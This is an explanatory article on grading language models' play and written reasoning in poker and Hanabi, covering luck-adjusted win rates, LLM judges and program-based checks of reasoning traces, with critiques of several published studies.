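# Using Language Models to Grade Reasoning in Card Games

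## What is graded and why winnings are not enough

Researchers have used card games to test artificial intelligence for decades, and in recent years they have also used them to test large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads a description of the cards and the play so far, writes some reasoning, and names an action. An evaluator can then assess how well the model played, using its chips or points, or how well it reasoned, which the score may not reflect. To assess the reasoning, some researchers ask a second language model to grade the written text. To interpret that grade, readers need some knowledge of the games, a little game theory, and an understanding of why chip counts are not enough to judge reasoning.

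### The games

Poker is an imperfect-information game, which means players must act without seeing everything relevant to the decision. Each player hides their cards, and the opponent can only draw inferences from the betting, whereas in chess both players see the whole board. A poker player may bet chips, call (match a bet), raise (increase it), fold (give up the hand and the pot), or check (pass when there is no bet to match).

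Kuhn poker is close to the smallest game that involves bluffing. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and take one card. In a single round of betting, either may bet one more chip. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Leduc hold'em, a game that researchers built for AI experiments, uses six cards, with three ranks in each of two suits. Each player gets one private card and bets, then a shared card is turned face up and the players bet again. A private card that pairs the shared card wins, so a weak hand can become the best halfway through the game.

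People play Texas hold'em for money. Each player gets two private cards from a full deck, and five shared cards arrive in stages (three on the flop, one on the turn, one on the river). Players bet before the flop and after each stage. The limit version fixes the size of every bet, while no-limit lets players bet everything they have. Much of the research uses the two-player no-limit game, called "heads-up" no-limit.

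Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, with no betting. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own, and they try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from one to five. They may share information only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number, so much of the skill is working out why a partner gave a particular hint.

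### The vocabulary of a poker decision

A poker player rarely knows the opponent's exact hand and so thinks about a range, which is the set of hands a player could hold given the play so far, with a probability for each. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the questions one professional works through before acting. Ranges come near the top of that list, well before any guess about the opponent's psychology.

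Equity is a hand's expected share of the pot against a stated range of opposing hands, assuming no more bets are made. Pot odds are the size of a call divided by the pot after the call. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, including the opponent's bet, and calling costs 5. The pot after the call is 15, so the player needs 5/15, or 33%, equity to break even. A player who calls with 20% equity gets back 3 chips on average for the 5 spent. This calculation is exact only when no betting can follow, because later bets can make a call worth more or less.

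Kuhn poker is small enough to show how these ideas fit together. Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks, and the second player bets. The pot is now 3 chips and a call would make it 4, so the first player needs 25% equity to call. The second player should always bet a king. If the second player also bet every jack as a bluff, the queen would be the better hand half the time and the first player should always call, but if the second player never bluffed, the first player should always fold. Betting the jack one time in three makes the second player's betting range three-quarters kings and one-quarter jacks. The queen then has 25% equity, so calling and folding have the same expected value.

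That one-in-three bluff belongs to an equilibrium strategy, one from which no player gains by deviating alone. Poker players call it GTO, for "game-theory optimal". It is also a mixed strategy, meaning the player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often will at least break even on average against any opponent.

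A solver is a program that computes an approximate equilibrium strategy and the value of each action. Many solvers play the game against themselves repeatedly, shifting probability at each decision towards the actions that would have done better. The value loss of an action is how much less it is worth than the best action, according to the solver. For the queen above, calling and folding both have a value loss of zero, so two players can reason to opposite actions and both be right. Full no-limit hold'em is too large to solve exactly, so solver values for it are approximations.

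### How much luck there is

Poker players measure results in big blinds per 100 hands, written bb/100. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong professional wins around 5 bb/100. Luck easily hides an edge of that size. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulation of a million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em between two identical players, in which the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. At that spread, it takes roughly 270,000 hands for a 5 bb/100 edge to be two standard errors above zero.

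Real matches show this. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and beat it by more than 9 bb/100, which professionals consider a huge margin. Even so, Burch and colleagues judged the result to be only on the edge of statistical significance. Winnings over shorter stretches are very weak evidence of skill. *Poker Arena* (2026) lists session results for seven language models that began each session with 1,000 chips. The GPT entry won 565 chips in the first session and lost all 1,000 in the second.

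The problem is worse for a single hand. The player who calls with 20% equity wins one time in five, so grading by results would mark the same bad decision right in those cases and wrong in the rest.

One remedy is to play many hands and balance the deals. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran 900,000 hands between ten models on the Kaggle platform. The models played every sequence of deals twice, swapping seats and cards, so that neither side could profit from being dealt better cards. The organisers also collected the models' written reasoning but ranked the models on chips alone.

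### AIVAT and the GTO Wizard Benchmark

The other remedy is to estimate the luck and subtract it. AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", does this with a value function, which is a rough estimate of what each situation is worth to a player. At every random event whose probabilities the evaluator knows, AIVAT adds a correction to the result:

correction = expected value before the event − value after the outcome that occurred

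Suppose one card in five would complete a player's flush, and the value function values the position at +40 chips with the flush and −10 without it. The expected value before the card is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0. AIVAT subtracts 40 chips from the player's result if the flush arrives and adds 10 if it misses. These corrections average to zero over many deals, even if the value function is badly wrong. A poor value function removes less noise, but it does not bias the result towards either player.

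AIVAT applies the same correction to a player's own random choices if the evaluator knows that player's strategy. It also averages over all the private cards that player could have held given the betting. In a simulation by Burch and colleagues with a big blind of 2 chips, the standard deviation per hand fell from about 26 chips to 8. The same precision therefore took about a tenth as many hands.

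The saving can be larger with language models. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, analysed 71,439 hands from 15 language-model set-ups and found that AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. They also measured how many hands it took to estimate a win rate to within half a big blind per hand, a loose target equal to ±50 bb/100. They used an interval that remains valid when the evaluator checks it continuously. AIVAT needed a median of 56.5 hands, while raw chip results did not reach this precision for any set-up in the 4,028 to 5,000 hands available for each.

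The method is reliable only if the evaluator fixes the value function before seeing the data. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tuned a value function on the published hands of Pluribus, a program that had lost chips to professionals overall although AIVAT showed it to be superhuman. The tuned function made every player at the table appear to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because players win chips only from each other.

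The GTO Wizard Benchmark uses AIVAT to evaluate language models. GTO Wizard, a company that makes poker-training software, lets researchers test their programs against GTO Wizard AI, which approximates equilibrium play. GTO Wizard AI had earlier beaten Slumbot, the 2018 champion of the main computer poker competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. For the results published in March 2026, each model played 5,000 heads-up no-limit hands, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. The models had no calculator or other tools and were prompted to give one or two sentences of reasoning with each action.

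| Player | Chips won (bb/100) | Luck-adjusted win rate (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

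GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead in chips, but both were losing players once luck was removed. GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands, which falls to 5.52 after averaging over the hands its opponent, GTO Wizard AI, could have held. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for opponent choices that happened to favor GPT-5.4 leaves −17.84. The top three models are too close together to rank confidently. GPT-4, the oldest model in the table, would have lost less by folding every hand.

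Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tested two somewhat newer models against the same opponent in April and May 2026. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. When they added advice written by expert players for each type of situation and narrowed the choice of actions, the losses fell to 5.7 and 8.7, though the second figure has a standard error of 6.4. Models released since then may well do better. Even so, a win rate evidently describes a model together with its prompt, since the same model can lose half as much with better instructions.

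### What a luck-free win rate leaves out

Winnings also depend on the opponent. Grok 4 won 27.1 bb/100 in the Kaggle tournament but lost 60.0 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI. The stacks and prompts also differed, so the opponent does not explain the whole gap. Within the tournament, though, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings and owed its high total to large margins in favourable ones.

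Some mistakes lose nothing against an equilibrium opponent. Provost and colleagues distinguish expected-value mistakes, where a player loses value by taking an action that equilibrium play never uses, from frequency mistakes, where the action is acceptable but the player chooses it too often or too rarely. For example, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses badly to anyone who notices the habit. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so the benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes. It misses frequency mistakes such as GPT-5.3's habit of reraising before the flop only with its very best hands, which would let an attentive opponent know exactly when to fold.

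The larger problem is that a win rate reduces thousands of decisions to one number. Two players can lose at the same rate when one misjudges ranges and the other misreads its own cards. Provost and colleagues found misreadings in what the models wrote, which they could not have identified from the chip count. In about 2% of its hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether cards shared a suit, and the error carried through the rest of the hand.

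### Traces and judges

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it names its action. A judge is a language model that grades a trace written by itself or another model. The researcher gives the judge the trace, a rubric of written criteria and score levels, and usually the cards and the betting. The judge returns a score and often a short justification. For example, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score poker traces from 0 to 2. The judge grades only the text, which may not reflect how the model actually chose its action.

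Grading reasoning is harder than it sounds because a trace can contain both a sound calculation and a false statement about the cards, and a judge has to notice both. In one of the misread hands, GPT-5.3 held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, and its opponent had raised to 2.25 big blinds. The model correctly wrote that it needed about 28% equity to call, since it already had one big blind in the pot and calling cost another 1.25 towards a final pot of 4.5. But it misstated the hand as "Q9s", which is shorthand for a queen and a nine of the same suit.

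Researchers assess a judge's grades for reliability, bias and validity. Grades are reliable if a trace gets the same score when the judge grades it again or another judge does. Under the same rubric, a judge that gives the queen-nine trace 2 points on one run and 0 on the next is unreliable.

Bias is error in a consistent direction. For example, two traces might recommend the same fold based on the same pot-odds calculation, but one adds three irrelevant paragraphs. If the judge regularly scores the longer trace higher, it is biased towards length. Grading thousands of traces will average out random error but will not reduce this bias.

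A score is valid if it measures the quality it is named after. If the judge can see how each hand ended, it may give higher marks for "strategic reasoning" to calls that happened to win. The score would then partly measure luck, as chips won do.

A judge can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. One that checks the pot-odds sum in a trace but never compares the trace with the cards would wrongly give the queen-nine trace full marks for factual accuracy every time, and so would a second copy of the same judge. Regrading would never expose the error, so someone has to check the trace against the cards.

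## How three studies grade card-game reasoning

A judge can check a trace against the cards only if it is shown the cards, and the three studies that have graded card-game reasoning in most detail differ in what they showed the judge. Dai and colleagues gave their judge the player's cards, the betting and a calculated equity. *Poker Arena* gave its judge the cards when grading bluffs, but not when grading how well players read their opponents. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had a judge compare what two players wrote about the same hint, without asking whether either was right.

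### Principles, facts and consistency

Dai and colleagues wanted to explain why language models lose at poker to conventional game-playing programs. They noticed three recurring faults in the models' reasoning traces. The models relied on rules of thumb where a professional would calculate, got basic facts wrong, and sometimes acted against their own conclusions, which the researchers call the "knowing-doing gap". The researchers wrote a separate judge prompt for each fault.

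The traces come from two-player Leduc hold'em and limit Texas hold'em. Both players start every hand with 100 chips, and the blinds are 1 and 2. A model plays 50 hands against a conventional program and then replays the same 50 from the other seat. The prompt describes the model as a professional player, lists its position, cards, any shared cards, the betting round, the pot and the legal actions, and asks for the optimal action. For grading, the researchers sampled 20 traces from each of five models.

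Anyone repeating the study should first correct the player prompt. In the printed limit hold'em examples, the rules in the prompt give each player exactly one private card, but the prompt then lists two. A model that repeated this rule in its trace would be copying a factual error from its instructions.

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every trace three times on each criterion, using these levels:

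| Score | Heuristic reasoning | Factual alignment | Action-reasoning consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only intuition or surface impressions | Major errors, such as calling a pair of aces weak | The reasoning clearly points to a different action |
| 1 | A mixture of intuition and strategic reasoning | Minor errors in a mostly correct account | The reasoning is mixed, and the action fits only part of it |
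| 2 | Mainly sound game theory or probability | No significant errors | The reasoning clearly supports the action |

The name of the first criterion is confusing, because a high heuristic-reasoning score means the trace relied very little on heuristics.

For all three criteria, the judge receives the game situation, the trace and the final action. For heuristic reasoning and factual alignment, it also receives figures from an equity calculator, including the probability of winning. The factual prompt adds both players' ranges and a list of errors to look for, such as misstated probabilities, a wrong pot size or misread cards. The prompt also includes an instruction not to mark a trace down for a strategic preference, such as raising where another player would call. The consistency judge gets no equity figures and does not need them, since it only compares the reasoning with the action.

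The researchers assigned target scores by hand to a small pilot set of good, medium and poor traces, then revised the wording of the criteria until the judge reproduced those scores. For comparison, they also graded 20 professional-style traces written by GPT-5, and all 20 scored 2 on every criterion.

One of their examples shows how much a single trace's grade can depend on the criterion. GPT-4o held the king of spades and the ten of clubs before the flop. It wrote that the hand was too weak to continue profitably and that folding would save chips for better hands. It then concluded that the optimal decision was to call, but folded. An equity calculator put the hand's equity at about 60%.

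Dismissing a 60% hand as too weak looks like a major factual error, which would score 0. Two careful graders could disagree about the consistency score without misreading the rubric. The stated conclusion was to call and the action was to fold, which suggests a 0. But most of the trace supports folding, so the action fits part of the reasoning, which matches the description of a 1.

Dai and colleagues do not list this trace as a case of the knowing-doing gap. Their example of the gap is a hand in which, by their account, Qwen2.5-3B decided that folding a ten and a three was optimal and then raised. In the trace they print, the model has a ten and a two, calls the hand "decent", concludes that raising is optimal, and raises. Under their rubric, this trace should score well on consistency but badly on facts, because the model described a ten and a two of different suits as a "suited connector",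 which means neighbouring ranks in the same suit. The researchers may have printed the wrong hand, but the published example does not illustrate the gap.

Each judge prompt asks for the score before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so the score of 0, 1 or 2 is fixed before the judge cites any evidence. The explanation may then justify the score without having helped determine it.

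The heuristic-reasoning prompt also opens by wrongly describing the task as evaluating the "factual correctness" of the reasoning, in the same words as the factual prompt. The instructions about heuristics come later. A judge that followed the opening might mark down a well-structured argument for a wrong number, even though factual correctness is supposed to be scored separately. In a similar but smaller error, the consistency prompt requires the judge to enter its consistency score in a field labelled as a factual-correctness score. The paper reports no run with the wording corrected, so the effect on the results is unknown.

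These are the average scores:

| Model | Leduc: heuristic | Leduc: factual | Leduc: consistency | Limit: heuristic | Limit: factual | Limit: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
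| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.88 |

The models differ most in factual alignment. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.18 for it in Leduc, which means that more than four in five of its scores were zero. It still averaged 1.53 for consistency, because an action can follow from the reasoning in a trace even when that reasoning gets the cards wrong and reaches the wrong conclusion. A high consistency score is therefore not evidence of good poker reasoning.

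On heuristic reasoning, o4-mini's score is far from those of the other four models. Size seems to make little difference beyond the smallest model. Qwen2.5-72B has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B but scored only 0.08 higher in Leduc.

Smaller gaps deserve little weight. Each figure appears to be an average of 60 scores, from three runs on each of 20 traces, so 0.95 and 0.98 differ by only two points in total. Scoring the same trace three times also gives much less information than scoring three different traces.

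GPT-4.1-mini is also one of the players in the table, so it graded its own traces. It received the highest factual and consistency scores in Leduc, but we can't tell from the table whether the traces deserved them or the model favored its own writing. Its heuristic-reasoning score was only 0.98, so any such preference did not raise every grade.

### Bluffs and reads of opponents

*Poker Arena* relies on judges much less. It scores each model from 0 to 1 on nine axes and averages them:

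- bet sizing
- bluffing
- opponent reading
- composure after losses
- adaptability
- prediction accuracy
- strategic mixing
- factual accuracy
- positional awareness

Five of the nine axes use only the record of actions, and two (prediction and factual accuracy) use a program that searches the traces for particular claims and compares them with the facts. Only bluffing and opponent reading use a judge, which supplies a quarter of the bluffing score and half of the opponent-reading score, or about 8% of the average across all nine axes.

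The seven models played no-limit Texas hold'em at the same table for 50 sessions of 20 hands, and the blinds rose every five hands, from 5 and 10 to 50 and 100. At every decision, the prompt gave the cards, the betting so far, the calculated pot odds, and statistics on how often each opponent entered pots and raised. It also included private notes the model had written after earlier hands. Opponents appeared only as "Player 1", "Player 2" and so on, so a model could not use prior information about a rival's brand.

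Each model replied with an action, a bet size where needed, and two or three sentences of reasoning. The judges graded these sentences. Five of the seven models also had a separate reasoning stage before replying, but the judges did not see that longer text.

For the bluffing axis, a program first finds the bluffs. It counts any bet, raise or all-in after the flop in which the player's equity, estimated from 1,000 random completions of the shared cards, was below 35%. The score is then

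bluffing = 0.40 × success + 0.25 × intent + 0.20 × texture + 0.15 × deception signal

Success is the share of bluffs that made every remaining opponent fold. Texture is the share of bluffs made when the shared cards suit a bluff, for example when they include an ace or a pair. The deception signal is half the player's rate of calling with weak hands, divided by its bluffing rate and capped at 1.

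Intent is the share of bluffs in which a single judge, GPT-5.4-mini, finds that the player showed awareness that its hand was weak. The judge receives the player's cards, the shared cards, the pot, the bet, the equity and the player's written reasoning. It returns a yes or no, up to three key phrases from the reasoning and a one-sentence justification.

This question is narrower than the name "intent" suggests. A player might write that its hand is weak but probably better than the opponent's, and bet hoping for a call. The judge should answer yes, and the bet would count as an intentional bluff even though the player didn't want the opponent to fold.

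Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, and its figures show how the parts combine. It made six bluffs, of which four succeeded and five came on suitable cards, and the judge answered yes for all six. Its deception signal was 0.955. The score is therefore

0.40 × 0.667 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.833 + 0.15 × 0.955 = 0.827

The score would have dropped to about 0.79 if the judge had answered no for one bluff, and risen to about 0.89 if one more opponent had folded. With so few bluffs, the result depends heavily on how opponents happened to respond. *Poker Arena* requires 20 attempts before it treats a bluffing score as fully reliable.

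The deception signal is also hard to defend. It rises when a player makes more weak calls or bluffs less often, and neither has much to do with deception. A model that never bluffed would still receive the full 0.15 for this part.

Opponent reading has two equal halves. For the first, a program measures how much a player's mix of folds, checks, calls, bets, raises and all-ins changes from one opponent to another. A player that acts identically against everyone gets zero. The second half comes from a panel of three judges, which grades up to 50 traces per player on this scale:

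| Score | What the trace contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of an opponent |
| 1 | A general remark about an opponent |
| 2 | A named opponent, a tendency the player has observed, and a change of strategy because of it |

The program averages the judges' scores for each trace, averages those averages across traces, and divides by two to get a number between 0 and 1.

A raise by Claude Opus 4.6 shows what earns a 2. Claude held the ace and queen of hearts and faced a raise from Player 4. It wrote that Player 4 had been playing few hands and, according to its notes, had folded even strong hands to further reraises, so a large reraise would force a difficult choice. This earns a 2 because Claude named an opponent, cited a tendency it had observed and adjusted its play to it.

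The judges, however, see only the betting round, the action and the reasoning, not Claude's notes, Player 4's statistics or the earlier hands. If Claude had invented the tendency, the same sentences would deserve the same 2. The score measures how specifically a model writes about its opponents, not whether what it writes is true.

The score may also reflect how well a model follows instructions. The player prompt tells every model to classify its opponents from their statistics and to assign them ranges. The judges would give a 0 to a model that uses this information well but mentions only its own cards in its two or three sentences of reasoning.

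*Poker Arena* uses one judge to grade whether a player knew its hand was weak, because judges seldom disagree on this simple question and two more would add cost with little benefit. It uses three to grade how well a player read its opponent, because that is more open to interpretation and judges tend to favour writing by models from their own family, meaning the same developer. Because of this bias, no judge may grade a player from its own family.

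The published details do not fit this rule. GPT-5.4-mini judges the bluffs although GPT-5.4 is one of the players. The opponent-reading panel consists of GPT, Gemini and Claude models, and all three families also play. Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi therefore have three available judges from other families, but GPT, Gemini and Claude have only two. The paper does not explain whether another judge replaces the missing one.

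If a judge can't grade its own model's traces and no other judge replaces it, different panels grade different players. Suppose the GPT judge is lenient and gives a trace 2, while the Gemini and Claude judges give it 1. The trace would average 1.33 if Grok wrote it but 1 if GPT-5.4 did, because the GPT judge would be excluded. A rule meant to remove one bias can therefore introduce another unless the judges are about equally strict.

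The paper is also unclear about how scores are combined. The main text describes a majority vote, but the appendix describes an average. For scores of 0, 2 and 2, a majority vote gives 2 and an average gives 1.33, so anyone repeating the study would have to choose between them.

Grok scored highest on bluffing and on opponent reading, where it got 0.46. The paper doesn't break down the opponent-reading score, so 0.46 could describe a model that writes sharp comments about its opponents but plays almost the same way against all of them, or one that adapts well but rarely mentions it. GPT-5.4 scored highest on composure (0.89) and positional awareness (0.83), DeepSeek V3.1 on bet sizing (0.79), and Gemini 3.1 Pro on factual accuracy (0.74).

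Grok also had the highest average across the nine axes, at 0.61. But the seven models' 95% intervals all overlap, including those of Grok (0.53 to 0.70) and last-placed Kimi K2 (0.38 to 0.60), so the profile is more useful for spotting a model's possible weak points than for ranking the models.

### Whether two players understood each other

Hanabi hints are a different problem to grade because a hint succeeds only if the partner understands it, so Liang and colleagues graded statements in pairs. They describe the skill they wanted to measure as theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend.

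They tested 14 models in five-player games, with each model playing 30 to 50 games. The players had eight hint tokens and three lives, and lost a life whenever someone played a card that did not fit. At each turn a model read the rules, the state of the five colour stacks, the other players' cards, what it knew about its own, and the last ten actions. It had to reason in writing before choosing, but the judge does not grade that reasoning. It grades three short statements that the model adds to its reply:

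- **Rationale:** the hint-giver explains why it is giving the hint.
- **Interpretation:** the player who received the hint explains, before choosing its own action, why it thinks the partner gave it.
- **Prediction:** the hint-giver states how it expects the receiver to understand the hint.

After the game, the judge compares these statements and gives two scores from 0 to 10. The first-order score measures how closely the rationale and the interpretation match, and is meant to show how well the receiver understood the hint-giver. The second-order score measures how closely the interpretation and the prediction match, and is meant to show how well the hint-giver anticipated the receiver. Liang and colleagues average the scores over all the hints in a game and report them on a 100-point scale.

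The player prompt also needs a correction. It limits number hints to integers from 0 to 4, so a model that obeyed it could never point out a 5.

A more serious obstacle is that the paper doesn't name the judge model or include its prompt. It says only that an unsuitable judge could bias the scores. Without the prompt, there is no description of what separates a 6 from an 8, so another team could collect the same statements but would have to invent its own grading criteria.

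These are the scores of four of the 14 models:

| Model | First-order | Second-order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.1 | 68.3 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.7 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 20.7 | 41.3 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest average of all, and Llama-3.1-8B the lowest.

Both scores measure whether two statements agree, not whether either is correct. Suppose the red 1 is already on the table and a partner holds the second copy. The hint-giver overlooks the stack, hints red, and explains that the partner should play the red 1 because the team needs it next. The partner also overlooks the stack and writes that the hint must mean its red card is needed next. The two statements match almost perfectly and should score close to 10, but the team loses a life when the partner plays the card.

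Good reasoning can also produce a poor match. Suppose every stack stands at 1, and a player hints at a partner's blue 2 only to stop the partner from discarding it. The partner sees that any 2 would now fit, concludes that the hint means "play this card", and plays it successfully. The partner would lose marks for misreading the motive, even though playing the card was a better use of the hint than the one the player intended.

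Vague statements can also match easily. If the hint-giver writes that it wanted to share useful information about yellow cards, and the receiver writes that its partner wanted it to know about its yellow cards, the judge has little to mark down. If all five players were copies of the same model, as the set-up suggests, similar phrasing could raise the scores further. A sensible check would be to pair each interpretation with the rationale for a different hint. If the scores stayed high, that would show the judge was rewarding generic wording.

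All 14 models scored higher on first-order than on second-order matches. Liang and colleagues conclude that models interpret hints better than they predict how others will interpret them. The wording of the prompts may account for part of the gap. The rationale and the interpretation both explain why someone gave the hint, while the prediction describes what the partner will think of it, so the first two are likely to resemble each other more closely than either resembles the prediction.

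The second-order score also depends on the receiver. A hint-giver that reasonably expects a sensible reading will score badly if the receiver's reading is confused. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 20.7 could therefore come from poor predictions, unpredictable interpretations, or both. Pairing a weak hint-giver with strong receivers, and then a strong hint-giver with weak receivers, would help separate these explanations.

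The three designs compare as follows:

| | Dai and colleagues | *Poker Arena* | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Leduc and limit Texas hold'em, two players | No-limit Texas hold'em, seven players | Hanabi, five players |
| Text graded | Reasoning written before the action | Two or three sentences sent with the action | Rationale, interpretation and prediction for each hint |
| Amount graded | 20 traces per model, three runs each | Bluffs, plus up to 50 traces per model for opponent reading | All hints in 30 to 50 games per model |
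| What the judge sees | Situation, trace and action, with equity for two of three criteria | Bluffing: cards, pot, bet, equity and trace. Opponent reading: betting round, action and trace | Pairs of statements; any further context unspecified |
| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini for bluffing; GPT, Gemini and Claude models for opponent reading | Not named |
| Scale | 0 to 2 on each criterion | Yes or no for bluffing; 0 to 2 for opponent reading | 0 to 10 for each pair |
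| What a high grade means | Principled, accurate or consistent reasoning, depending on the criterion | Awareness of a weak hand, or a specific comment on an opponent | Two players' statements agree |

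## Separating what a program can check from what a judge must read

Checking each claim in a trace separately shows which facts the player got wrong, which a single score for factual accuracy doesn't. Each claim can go to the simplest checker that can settle it, since there is little reason to ask a judge about facts that a program can look up. Code can check anything that follows from the rules and the record of the hand, such as the cards, the pot, the price of a call and the order of play. An equity calculator can check a claim about hand strength once someone has specified the opponent's range. Claims about the best action need a solver, because they depend on how both players will act later in the hand. The judge handles the remaining claims, which depend on what the player meant.

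Finding the claims also takes some reading. A program can't compare "too weak to continue" with a number until someone has decided that the phrase is about equity. A judge can do this by copying out each claim and leaving the verdict to the program. If the judge copies a claim wrongly, a researcher can see the mistake in the trace, which is much easier than working out why a judge gave a 1 instead of a 2.

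### The king-ten trace, claim by claim

In the GPT-4o trace from Dai and colleagues, the model argued for folding a king and a ten, concluded that it should call, and then folded. The trace is short enough to check in full. GPT-4o was in the small blind and had posted 1 chip to its opponent's 2, so the pot held 3 chips and a call cost 1.

| Claim | Checker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The hand is a king and a ten of different suits | Code | True |
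| The pot is 3 chips, from blinds of 1 and 2 | Code | True |
| There are no bets yet | Code, once a reader settles the meaning | True of voluntary bets, but calling still costs 1 chip |
| The small blind has the advantage of acting first after the flop | Code | False |
| The hand is too weak to continue profitably | Equity calculator, then solver | Almost certainly false |
| Raising is not justified | Solver | Equity alone can't settle it |
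| Folding saves chips for stronger hands | Code | False in this experiment |
| The game-theory optimal decision is to call | Solver | Equity alone can't settle it |
| The action is the one the trace recommends | Code | False: the conclusion is "call" and the answer is "fold" |

The claim about hand strength matters most. Calling costs 1 chip and makes the pot 4, so the player needs 1/4, or 25%, equity to break even. The opponent has only posted a forced bet and could still hold any two cards, so the right comparison is with a random hand, against which king-ten has about 60% equity. If no more betting followed, calling would therefore gain 0.60 × 4 − 1 = 1.4 chips on average compared with folding. Later betting could reduce this gain, and calculating by how much would require a solver. But folding would be correct only if the player lost more than 1.4 chips on average in the later rounds,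 which is unlikely with a hand that is better than most.

The claim about position is wrong in two ways. In two-player hold'em, the small blind normally acts first before the flop and last after it. Acting first is also a disadvantage, because the opponent sees the player's action before deciding. The player prompt doesn't state the order of play after the flop, so a program should take it from the game's code. Dai and colleagues mention only the misjudged hand strength in this trace. A judge that found that error could easily stop there too, since it is enough for a score of 0.

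In this experiment, unlike in a tournament, the stacks reset after every hand, so saving chips for stronger hands has no benefit. The prompt doesn't mention the reset, however, so a fair grader might mark the model's claim that it should save chips as false without blaming the model for it.

A program can catch the mismatch between "call" and "fold" by comparing the last action the trace recommends with the answer. It should first confirm that the answer came from the model. In the printed output, both tags around "fold" are misspelled, so a strict parser would find no answer. Some platforms then substitute a default action. *Poker Arena*, for example, checks or folds when it can't parse a model's reply, and attaches a generic line of reasoning. This happened in fewer than 2% of replies, but a judge that graded those cases would be assessing the platform's choice.

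A judge still has to read some of the trace. GPT-4o called the hand "playable" from the small blind and two sentences later said it wasn't strong enough to continue. A program can't detect this conflict by checking a single number. A judge has to notice that both statements are about the same decision, and then decide whether the trace as a whole argues for folding or calling.

### Program checks that researchers already use

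A program can check an answer most easily if the model has to write it in a fixed place. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test 17 language models on eight games, including Texas hold'em. It divided each decision into two or three smaller questions with definite answers. In Surround, where two players steer growing lines and try not to crash, the model must list what is in the four neighbouring squares, which moves are possible, and whether a move leads to a safe path of at least ten empty squares. The model writes each answer in brackets after a fixed label, and a program works out the correct answer and compares the two.

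Lin and colleagues score most intermediate questions by accuracy. Where one answer is much more common than the others, they use an F1 score so that a model can't do well by always giving that answer. GPT-4o averaged only 0.52 out of 1 on the intermediate questions. Across models, scores on these questions were good predictors of game results, which suggests that the questions are relevant to playing well.

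The method doesn't grade anything outside the brackets, so a model could answer every question correctly, then ignore the answers and choose its move for a bad reason. The questions also change how the model plays. The prompts teach strategies from expert tutorials and tell the model what to work out before it acts, and Lin and colleagues found that this guidance improved play. If GPT-4o had been required to write "price: 25%" and "equity: 60%" before acting on its king and ten, it might well have called. The result would show how the model plays with a checklist, which may differ from how it plays without one.

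*Poker Arena* leaves the player free to write what it likes and searches the text afterwards. It combines the results into two scores:

factual accuracy = 0.35 × hand type + 0.25 × pot odds + 0.20 × no invented cards + 0.20 × draws

prediction accuracy = 0.40 × hand type + 0.40 × equity + 0.20 × range vocabulary

The hand-type part is the share of traces that correctly name the player's hand, such as a pair or a flush. It appears in both formulas, so a model that misreads its hand loses marks twice. The draws part checks whether the player has the draw it claims, where a draw is a hand that needs another card to complete. The range-vocabulary part is the share of traces that contain at least one of ten terms, such as "range", "blocker" or "frequency", whether or not the player uses the term sensibly.

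For pot odds, the program checks whether the model states a percentage within five points of the correct one. A model that states no percentage gets zero for this part, even if it used the pot odds to make its decision. The player prompt already supplies the correct percentage, so a model can also earn the marks just by copying it.

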